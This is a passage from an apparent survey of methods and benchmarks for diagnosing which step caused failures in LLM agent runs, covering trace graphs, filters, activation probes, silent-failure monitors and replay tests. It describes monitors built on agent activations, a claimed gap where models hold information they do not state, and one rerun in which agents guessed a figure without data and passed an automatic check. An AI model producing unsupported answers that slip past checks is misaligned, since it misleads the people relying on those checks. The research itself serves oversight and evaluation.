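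A constraint violation can be real without being the cause of the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. A content filter blocked the run at step 51, and AgentRx identified the block as the cause instead of the mistaken assumption. Constraints also can't capture information that nobody supplied. AgentRx never correctly classified the customer-service failures that came from incomplete information about what the user wanted.

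AgentScope uses a fixed set of checks for ten types of failure. One check tests whether an action contradicts the reason the agent gave for it. On AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs with planted failures, AgentScope identified the exact failing step in 28–31% of runs, while reading the whole trace with the same two models did so in 2–3%. This comparison favors AgentScope because Bi, Gao and colleagues planted the same types of failure that its checks look for. On Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 was about as accurate as step-by-step reading.

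AgentScope's highest score is 77.8%, on the short Who&When traces, with any answer within three steps of the labeled step counted as correct. It named the exact step in 31.8% of those traces. GPT-5.1 scored 79.4% under the same tolerance by reading the whole trace. In a nine-step trace, always answering "step 5" would be counted as correct if the labeled step were any from 2 to 8.

### Following dependencies backward

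Wang's own method, AgentTrace, builds a graph of the run. Arrows connect consecutive steps by the same agent, messages with their recipients, and steps that produce data with steps that use it. The program follows the arrows backward from the visible error and scores every step it reaches on 17 features, such as how early the step occurs and how many later steps depend on it. It doesn't use a language model, so it takes only 0.12 seconds per trace. AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of the 550 invented runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4.

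Most of this accuracy comes from the features that describe where a step stands in the trace, which reach 87.3% on their own. The features that describe the graph's structure reach 34.5%. Wang planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3 and tuned the method on 50 similar runs, so a program that favors early steps is bound to do well. Wang replies that early planning mistakes in deployed systems do shape everything that follows. TraceElephant partly supports this, since failures in Magentic-One and a coding agent began mostly in early steps. But in a third system, which assembles a new team for each task, failures began throughout the run, so AgentTrace's weights might have to be retuned for each system.

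Another limitation of AgentTrace is that it can only use the connections in the log. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, have a language model build the graph instead, so it can include influences that exist only in the text. Their method, CHIEF, works from large parts of the run to small ones:

1. A model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
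2. For each subtask, the model writes down what success would have required.
3. CHIEF works backward from the last subtask, finds those that missed their requirements, and narrows the search to suspicious agents and then steps.
4. For each suspicious step, it asks whether the agent had sound inputs. If so, the error began there. If not, CHIEF looks further upstream.

CHIEF also has rules for common ambiguities. If a planning agent keeps giving the same instruction after repeated failures, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. If the planner tries new approaches and the agent carrying them out keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent. It ignores errors that the agents later corrected.

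With DeepSeek-V3.2, CHIEF found the right step in 52.0% of short Who&When traces and 29.3% of long ones, compared with 13.5% and 5.2% for whole-trace reading. The graph accounts for only part of the gain, since the scores were 24.6% and 19.0% without the written requirements and the final check. Without them, the model also became worse at naming the agent on long traces.

If the model invents a connection, that mistake can make the diagnosis wrong. CHIEF also uses human solutions to similar questions to divide each run into subtasks. These solutions come from the same two question sets as the tasks in Who&When, though CHIEF excludes the solution to the question at hand. A company with a new kind of task would have no such solutions to use.

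### Reading less of the trace

Some methods remove text from the trace before a model diagnoses the failure. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, a filter that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. Its neural network compresses a description of each step and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unusual steps less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error marks a step as suspicious.

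DuoTrace converts each error into a score Z, which measures how far the step is from the average for its trace. It then adds a bonus if the step is stranger than its parent, meaning the step that called it:

R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of the parent)

Here α sets the size of the bonus, which helps distinguish the step where something changed from later steps that are strange only because they follow it. DuoTrace keeps the 20% of steps with the highest R (six steps in a 30-step trace), together with their parents and the steps they called, and gives this excerpt to a language model.

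The filter raised step accuracy on Who&When by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six diagnosers. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%. Combining the filter with CORRECT, an existing diagnoser that stores earlier errors, gave the highest accuracy, 58.7% on short traces and 31.0% on long ones. Shorter excerpts also save money by using fewer tokens, about 73% fewer for one model on the long traces.

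On long traces, DuoTrace's suspects included the labeled step in 91.4% of cases, but the best diagnoser chose it in only 31.0%. The main difficulty on these traces is therefore recognizing the cause among a handful of suspicious steps. Similarly, cloud diagnosis agents often considered the true cause and then rejected it.

An unusual step may also be harmless, and DuoTrace could remove a harmful step before the model sees it because the step looks normal. For example, an agent might confidently apply last year's price list in a step that resembles hundreds of successful ones.

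TrajAudit, a method for coding agents, avoids this risk by hiding text instead of deleting it. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested it on 102 failed coding runs that averaged 52 steps. About three quarters of the text in these traces is tool output, such as long lists of files. TrajAudit first uses the failed test to guess which phase of the work went wrong. It then hides every tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". A model investigates the shortened trace and can reopen any hidden output.

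With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact failing step in 52.0% of runs, while whole-trace reading found it in 24.5%. Providing a correct solution to the coding task helped whole-trace reading slightly but lowered TrajAudit's score to 49.0%. The paper suggests that the solution draws attention to the code and away from earlier planning mistakes. The drop is only three runs, so it could also be due to chance.

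The same experiment measured whether each diagnoser explained the failure correctly.

| Diagnoser | Right step | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 42.4% |
| Step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| TrajAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| TrajAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 45.9% |

Reading the whole trace often produced the right explanation but the wrong step number. For someone who wants to rewrite an instruction, that may be more useful than the right step number with the wrong explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the explanations, including its own, which might have biased the grades in its favor, although it agreed with human graders on 93.3% of a sample.

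### Training a model on planted errors

AgenTracer trains a model for failure attribution. Its training data come from runs with planted errors and from replays with a changed step, so the developers know which step caused the failure without asking experts to read every trace. The model has 8 billion parameters and is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to name the responsible agent and step directly from the trace.

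The CHIEF paper reports that AgenTracer identified 42.9% of failing steps in short Who&When traces and 20.7% in long ones. In the DuoTrace experiments, GPT-5 without a filter identified 18.3% and 12.1%, so AgenTracer, a small trained model, outperformed a much larger general one.

Such a model may learn to recognize planted errors rather than the mistakes agents make themselves, and it may do worse on traces from an unfamiliar harness. Outside researchers have had trouble checking this. Wang, Xie and Huo had to leave AgenTracer out of their comparison on coding traces because its developers had not yet released the trained model.

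### Scores in October 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Who&When traces. GPT-5.6 Terra located the failing step most often in short traces (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often in long traces (39.3%).

| Diagnoser | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
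| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, CHIEF and AgenTracer had the correct answer to each task, and the last three rows cover fewer traces. Still, results have improved a lot since 2025, and the best recent models do about as well with a simple prompt as older models do with an elaborate method. Using recent models with an elaborate method might do better still. Recent models are also much better at naming the agent responsible, which Opus 5 did correctly in 66.7% of short traces and 82.1% of long ones.

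The test sets in the October study are small. Its percentages are consistent with 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. For 33 correct answers out of 63, the interval is about 40% to 64%. On short traces, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Opus 5 by one trace.

### Signals inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models have information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers. As a language model reads text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran each trace through seven small models and saved the activations at the end of every step. They then used traces with known labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

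s = w · x + b

Here x is the list of rescaled activations, w contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. On a new trace, the probe picks the step with the highest score. The model stays unchanged.

The probes were far more accurate than the models' answers. For Qwen 7B on short traces, the probe found 47.6% of the failing steps, while the best of three prompts found 14.3%, which is worse than guessing. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

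The evidence doesn't fully support the name. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labeled traces. Activations also reflect how far into the trace a step is and which agent is acting, so a probe could learn where experts tend to place their labels. AgentTrace shows how well causes can be located from position alone when they cluster. A probe trained only on step numbers and agents' names would show how much of the gap between the probes and the prompted models this explains.

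The probes may also succeed because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of a step can't reflect anything that happens afterward. The later symptom therefore can't mislead the probe as it misleads a model that answers after reading the whole trace. For the same reason, the probe can detect that a step looks suspicious, but not that it led to the failure.

Zheng and colleagues developed an intervention called grafting to bring the hidden information into the answer. It uses attention heads, small parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on. When the model is about to answer, some heads focus on the failing step more often than others do. A different set of heads strongly influences which step number the model writes. Grafting takes up to five heads of the first kind, finds the step that most of them focus on, and adjusts heads of the second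 kind to favor that step's number. The researchers need labeled traces to choose the heads, but not to diagnose a new trace.

The table shows the percentage of steps that each approach found.

| Model | Short: best prompt | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Long: best prompt | Long: probe | Long: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
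| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Grafting located the failing step more often than the best prompt for every model, but the gain varied. For the smallest Qwen model, it slightly outperformed the probe. For Qwen 7B on long traces, it located the failing step in only one more of the 28 traces than the best prompt did, and accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell from 64.3% with the best prompt to 32.1%.

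These results show that some attention heads contain useful information and that the researchers can transfer it to the answer. They don't show that the model had reached the right conclusion and failed to report it, because grafting supplies the conclusion by counting where the heads focus. The largest of the seven models has 7 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in the much larger models that do best with a simple prompt. Developers who use those models through a company's interface can't try either technique, because both require access to activations.

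## What the accuracy scores measure

A high step accuracy is evidence of good diagnosis only if there is no easier way to get the same score. AgentTrace, the graph method from the previous section, got most of its accuracy from the positions of steps in the trace. Two audits published in October 2026 found that on several benchmarks, a diagnoser could match or beat a capable model without reading the trace at all.

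### Always naming the last step

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies runs of τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer by looking up and changing records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Many failures are silent, meaning the agent stops before finishing the job, produces no error and ends with a polite message.

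To find the decisive step, a program restores the database as it stood after each step and applies the task's correct actions from there. If they produce the right final state, the failure could still have been avoided at that point. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions no longer produce that state. For example, if an agent cancels a reservation it should have changed, and no tool can restore it, the cancellation is the decisive step. But if the agent hands the customer to a human without changing anything, no step made the right final state unreachable. These failures are called omissions, and by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up.

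Most of the failures were omissions. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), with rates of 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. Because agents give up at or near the end of a run, a rule that always names the last step does very well wherever omissions are common. The table compares this rule with the best method in the study's main comparison.

| Agent and task | Failed runs | Always last | Best method |
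|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 32% |

The rule does badly on the Qwen runs because that agent more often failed by making a harmful change, which can happen anywhere in a run. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, and random guessing was right 42.5% of the time. Both figures are high because many of these runs have only a few steps. The sample is small, but it supports the conclusion that the rule's success came from the labeling convention.

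The convention also makes some sensible diagnoses look wrong. On Llama 70B runs of at least six steps, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases and matched the label in only six. Many people would also look for an early mistake. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral Small 24B, that the point where the agent gives up counts as the cause of an omission, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the Llama 70B runs. Mistral's accuracy was still lower than it would have been if it had always named the last step.

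### Positional lift

The proposed correction is to subtract what a diagnoser could score without reading the run:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Here L is the positional lift, Acc(f) is the step accuracy of method f, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best content-blind rule. The standard rules name the first, middle or last step. To avoid choosing a rule that was just lucky, the audit picks the best one on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over many such splits.

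Suppose a benchmark has 200 failed runs and the labeled step is the last one in 140 of them. Always choosing the last step gives an accuracy of 70%, so a method that is right in 120 runs has an accuracy of 60% and a lift of 60 − 70 = −10 points. On a second benchmark, also with 200 runs, the best rule is right in only 30. A method that is right in 70 runs has an accuracy of 35% and a lift of 35 − 15 = +20 points. The second result is better evidence of skill, even though the accuracy is lower. The first method may still be using information in the trace, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it is.

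The correction needs only the labels and a method's accuracy, so Naagarajan and Streif could apply it to published results on Who&When. The best rule that ignores a trace's content was right in 15.9% of short traces (by always choosing the first position) and 12.1% of long ones (by always choosing the last). RAFFLES, in the first row, is another attribution method.

| Method | Short: accuracy | Short: lift | Long: accuracy | Long: lift |
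|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | +27.0 | 20.7% | +8.6* |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | 17.2% | +5.1* |
| CHIEF | not included | not included | 29.3% | +17.2 |
| Best original procedure (2025) | 25.4% | +9.5* | 8.6% | −3.4* |

An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. RAFFLES keeps a clear advantage on both short and long traces, CHIEF on long ones, and AgenTracer and CORRECT on short ones. AgenTracer's training on planted errors therefore seems to carry over to natural failures, at least in short traces.

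Always naming the second step is a stronger baseline than these three rules. It is right in 26.0% of short traces, slightly more often than the best procedure from 2025. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still beat it by 12 to 26 points. GPT-5.6 Terra beats it by about 26 points, scoring 52.4% in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but that study used only about half of the short traces.

None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves kept a statistically reliable advantage on agent traces after the correction. Two small models did on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. On one set of school-level problems, for instance, Qwen 7B was right 52.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best rule. The correction can therefore detect skill when a method has it.

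### Noticing a silent failure

A silent failure has to be detected before it can be diagnosed. The same study compared several detection methods on 660 τ-bench runs by Llama 8B, of which only 64 succeeded. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that labeled every run a failure would be right 90% of the time.

The study therefore uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 90 and 40, and two successful runs score 60 and 20. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

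| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B reading the transcript | 0.433 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance in the agent's activations | 0.787 |

Mistral, a different model from the one the agent used, labeled 99% of the runs failures. As a fairer test, Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability Mistral assigned to failure, but the ranking was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501). The transcript often doesn't show whether a run succeeded. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

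The best signal came from inside the agent. Just before each action, the monitor records the model's activations, a list of d numbers h₁ to h_d. From successful runs alone, it has already calculated the average μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The distance of a step from normal is

z = √( (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

and the score of a run is its largest z. This requires no examples of failure, but it does require access to the model's activations and a new set of successful runs when the agent or the kind of task changes. It is also weaker on the hardest cases. Among runs without even a tool error, AUROC was 0.624.

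An AUROC near 0.8 still produces many false alarms when failures are rare. A version of the monitor that combines activations with wording and tool errors catches 63% of failures when it is allowed to flag 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would flag about 32 failures and 95 successes, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real. If only ten of the 1,000 runs failed, about 6% of its alarms would be real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first.

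The judge's result comes from one fairly small model with one prompt, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. But in a broader test cited by the study, Advani (2026) tried five judges with five prompting strategies on the newer τ²-bench, and no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. A judge that could inspect the database would have the evidence these judges lacked, but it would cost more to run.

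### Failures made to order

Omissions are hard to label because no step clearly caused them. *Who&When Pro* avoids the problem by injecting errors into exact replays of successful runs. At a chosen step, a program adds a prompt instruction that makes the model commit a specific kind of error, such as repeating itself or claiming to remember something it never saw. The agent then continues without the instruction. The benchmark keeps the run only if it now fails, which excludes errors the agent recovers from.

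The 12,326 failures come from 26 benchmarks, with tasks involving text, images and video, and no group of experts could label them all by hand. The comparison with the original run is good evidence that the error mattered, although an unrelated mistake in the newly generated steps could in principle have caused a failure instead.

Injected failures seem to be much easier to diagnose than natural ones. *ReCast*, which trains a small network on another model's activations, reports tests on both. The table shows the share of failing steps that each diagnoser found.

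| Diagnoser | Who&When, short (natural) | Who&When, long (natural) | Who&When Pro, text (injected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

Part of the difference comes from the length of the runs. The text runs in *Who&When Pro* average 5.9 steps, and the coding runs have at most three steps. ReCast also trained on runs from *Who&When Pro* before being tested on it, whereas for Who&When it trained on a separate collection.

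The position of the faulty step explains some of the rest. *ReCast* includes a rule that always names the first step, which is right on only 7.4% of injected errors, but it has no rule that names the last. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests a rule that names either the last or the second-to-last step, whichever suits the agent system. This rule is right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs, well above GPT-5.6 Luna's score when it reads the whole trace at once but below its score when it reads step by step.

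### What an injected error leaves behind

Injection can also mark the faulty step in ways unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao examined 311 runs by ALFAgent, a text-game agent that finds and moves household objects. The agent writes out its reasoning at each step up to and including the injected error, but the steps generated afterwards contain none. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the steps say. GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time by reading the runs.

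A simple classifier could also find the faulty step from its wording. It scored each step without seeing any others and found the error in all 311 runs. It found 95.2% of errors in runs by another system, smolagents, where the reasoning normally continues to the end. Some errors are obvious from a single step, as when the agent decides that a CD will do as a cellphone because both are small handheld media devices. Others should require comparing steps. In one run, the agent writes that "the book has been accounted for", although it had just noted that the book was missing from the drawer. The classifier found that error too. Xu and Gao can't tell how often it detected an obvious mistake and how often it detected the style of the injected text.

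A cue does no harm if diagnosers ignore it, so the audit tested whether they used it. It filled the empty reasoning fields after each error with plausible text about the task. This moved the end of the reasoning to the last step without moving the error. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 for Claude Sonnet 5, but neither model moved any of its previously correct answers to the last step, so both had been looking for the error itself.

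Xu and Gao also trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on the benchmark's labels. Each found at least 99.7% of the errors in runs it had not trained on, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. With the added text, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points for the larger model and 98 to 99 for the smaller one. Anyone choosing a diagnoser by its score on the runs without that text would have picked one of the trained models, which could fail on ordinary runs where the agent keeps reasoning after its mistake.

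### Rankings that depend on the mix or the metric

The test set of AFTraj, another benchmark in the same audit, has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. The "word classifier" in the table is given only one turn at a time, and the probe uses a model's activations.

| Diagnoser | Injected | Natural | Benchmark score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 42.9% |
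| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 59.2% |

On the released mix, the probe scores highest and the word classifier ties with GPT-4.1. If half of the failures were natural, DeepSeek would score highest and GPT-4.1 would be well ahead of the word classifier. The second column is most relevant to a developer whose agents fail on their own. But every coding failure in the test set is injected, so the gap may partly reflect the type of task rather than the type of failure.

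The choice of metric can hide a difference just as large. Aegis, a benchmark of 600 conversations among agents, tests whether a model can identify the agents at fault. Its micro-F1 score gives partial credit when only some of the accused agents were at fault. Xu and Gao show that accusing every agent in every conversation scores 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer must name exactly the right set of agents, accusing everyone succeeds in 1.5% of conversations and GPT-4.1 succeeds in 20.7%. That difference matters to a developer who has to investigate each accused agent.

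### Long runs that failed on their own

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of natural failures among these benchmarks, with 1,140 failed runs from software engineering, command-line work, travel planning, consumer services and web browsing. Half of the runs have at least 145 steps. The labeled cause typically comes 48 steps before the end, so guessing the last step every time would rarely be correct.

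In one run, an agent planning a two-night trip records nightly hotel prices as the price of the whole stay. Later agents check the plan and correct a separate mistake in the food and activities budget, but they leave the hotel total wrong. Step 73, where the hotel mistake enters, doesn't look unusual, so a diagnoser has to connect it with the pricing rule and the final itinerary to identify the mistake.

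Diagnosers do much worse on such runs. With the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, five existing methods found 30.4–36.4% of failing steps on Who&When but only 2.8–13.2% on these runs. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 24.1% with a new method, which retrieves suspicious steps together with the instructions that led to them and checks whether the error was already in the instruction. Newer or larger models help somewhat. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of failing steps by reading the whole trace and 30.0% with the new method. The runs differ from those in Who&When in subject as well as length, so length alone may not explain the drop.

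Always blaming the role most often at fault in that kind of task identifies the right role in 40.3% of runs, compared with 19.0–27.5% for the five existing methods and 51.1% for the new one. This simple guess has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies from the test set itself, but a developer with records of past failures could make a similar guess. The overall scores also depend on how many runs come from each source, as they do on AFTraj. Travel planning supplies 60% of the runs and is unusually hard. If all five sources counted equally, the new method's step accuracy would be 28.3%.

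When failures occur naturally instead of being injected, people have to judge which step caused them, and they often disagree. Two annotators who independently labeled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of 1,200 runs, including some that remained ambiguous. Long traces often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 real agent traces in TRAIL have more than one marked error, and the average is about four per trace. Comparing a diagnosis with a single labeled step can't show whether fixing the diagnosed error would have made the run succeed.

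## Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

A more direct way to check a diagnosis is to restore the run to its state just before the suspected step, change that step and let the agent continue. Researchers call this replay. If the agent now succeeds, the diagnosis may have been right, or the agent may have succeeded by chance.

Replay produces evidence that the trace doesn't contain. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove that this matters when a failure has two possible causes. Let β measure how similar the existing evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 (it reveals the cause) to 1 (it is equally likely under both). If the causes have probabilities p and 1 − p, no amount of rereading can bring the chance of choosing the wrong repair below p(1 − p)β². New checks can. With the best decision rule, the chance of error after n checks is at most

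½ × β × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

where each ρ measures, on the same scale, how similar the result of that check would look under the two causes.

When the coding agent's test timed out, the trace didn't record the server's load. It therefore looks the same whether the code was slow or the server was busy, so β is 1. If both causes are equally likely, a diagnoser who only rereads the trace will be wrong half the time. The diagnoser could instead rerun the unchanged code on an idle machine. If it passes 90% of the time when the server caused the timeout and 10% of the time when the code did, then ρ = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. The upper limit on the error falls to 30% after one check and 11% after three independent checks. The best rule's actual error is lower, at 10% after one check and about 3% after three.

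### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score diagnosers. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. At the end of a run, a program compares the company's records with the correct result. The test of a diagnosis has five stages:

1. A diagnoser reads a failed run and names one step and one action that the agent should have taken there.
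2. The program starts the task again and repeats every recorded action before that step, checking that each tool returns exactly what it returned the first time.
3. It carries out the new action and shows the agent the result.
4. The same agent continues on its own. The program does this five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. The program repeats the procedure with the agent's original action in place of the new one. This is the placebo.

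The new action must be a single tool call, and the program deletes or shortens any free text in it, so a diagnoser can't just send the agent the solution.

Canale and Soulis call the score causal repair. For a new action a′ at step t, where the agent originally took action a,

causal repair = (successes with a′) / k − (successes with a) / k

where k is the number of continuations, here five.

In one run of 44 steps, an agent handled a complaint about late deliveries. The final check found a single fault, a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The 13 diagnosers proposed these corrections:

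| Diagnosers | Step | New action | Successes | Placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Two models | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Two models | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

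The best emails score 5/5 − 1/5, or +80 points. Gemini chose the step just before the email and raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26, although the check had found nothing wrong with the refunds. No later email could correct that, so all five attempts failed. When the program repeated the original refund instead, the agent wrote a new email, which was good enough in three of five attempts. Gemini therefore scored 0/5 − 3/5, or −60 points.

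Five continuations provide little evidence about a single diagnosis. If the two actions were equally good, a split as uneven as five successes for one and one for the other would still occur about 5% of the time, and a split of three and none about 17%. A benchmark can average over many failures, but a developer with only one failure needs more continuations.

### Why the placebo matters

Agents often succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Canale and Soulis tried to exclude such failures from their benchmark. They kept a run only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most once in five when restarted at its first irreversible action. Yet when the program restarted these runs at random steps and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. This may be because a random step is often early enough for the agent to reread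 a document or look up an order it had missed. A diagnoser that chose steps blindly and changed nothing would get credit for these successes if there were no placebo to compare it with, but with the placebo it scored −0.6 points.

A rerun can also fail where the original run succeeded. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and ran each task three more times. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the model's temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. They also reran 536 failed tasks up to three times each without guidance, which repaired 6.90% of them.

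Some of those repairs did not fix the cause of the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the observations. In an unguided rerun, the agents answered 30% and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic check accepted the answer, even though the agents still could not get the data.

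*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) compared repairs with unchanged replays in seven combinations of agent system and task. In MathChat, a team of agents that solves math problems, unchanged replays rescued 42.1% of failures on a benchmark called GSMPlus. Repairing an error raised this to 49.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues had earlier reported a 49.0% success rate for their repair method, DoVer, with MathChat on the same benchmark, but they didn't compare it with unchanged replays. Their 49.0% is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the diagnoses, although the models and runs differed too much between the studies to prove that most of DoVer's successes there were luck.

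### Thirteen models on the same 62 failures

The full ReplayRCA results, from October 2026, cover 62 systematic failures with an average of 66 steps. The table shows some of the 13 diagnosers. The last column gives the share of failures in which the model chose the most common step in the other models' answers.

| Diagnoser | Rank | Causal repair | Chose the consensus step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | +51.3 | 79% |
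| Kimi K3 | 2 | +48.4 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | +45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | +42.9 | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | +36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | +32.3 | 68% |

The ranks are not reliable. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. In a separate test at that setting, Haiku rose by 15.2 points to +47.4, which would have placed it fourth.

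GPT-6 Astra agreed with the consensus most often but came eighth at repair. If a benchmark had used the consensus step as its label, Astra would have come first. The two scores can differ because fixing a run requires the right action as well as the right step. In the late-delivery run, three models chose step 34, but only two of them looked up a useful order.

Canale and Soulis also tested the rule of always naming the last step, which does well on some labeled benchmarks. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. When diagnosers chose the last step freely, though, the agent succeeded 90% of the time, usually because the run had lacked one action at the end.

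Failures with several faults were much harder to repair. A correct diagnosis of one error scores nothing if another error is enough to make the run fail. In the 13 runs where the final check found three or more kinds of fault, the average score was +13.4, compared with +73.5 in the 12 runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

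A single diagnosis is also less stable than a model's average score. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice. Its average scores were similar, at +37.1 and +33.5, but it chose the same step in only 74% of the runs, and its score on an individual run changed by 21 points on average. Someone planning to act on a diagnosis could ask for a second one and check whether they agree.

The agents in this study were small models, and one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. All the agents worked in one simulated business, on only two kinds of task. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but in 210 first attempts they found three systematic failures, none stable enough to use. The results may therefore not apply to capable agents, whose failures could be subtler.

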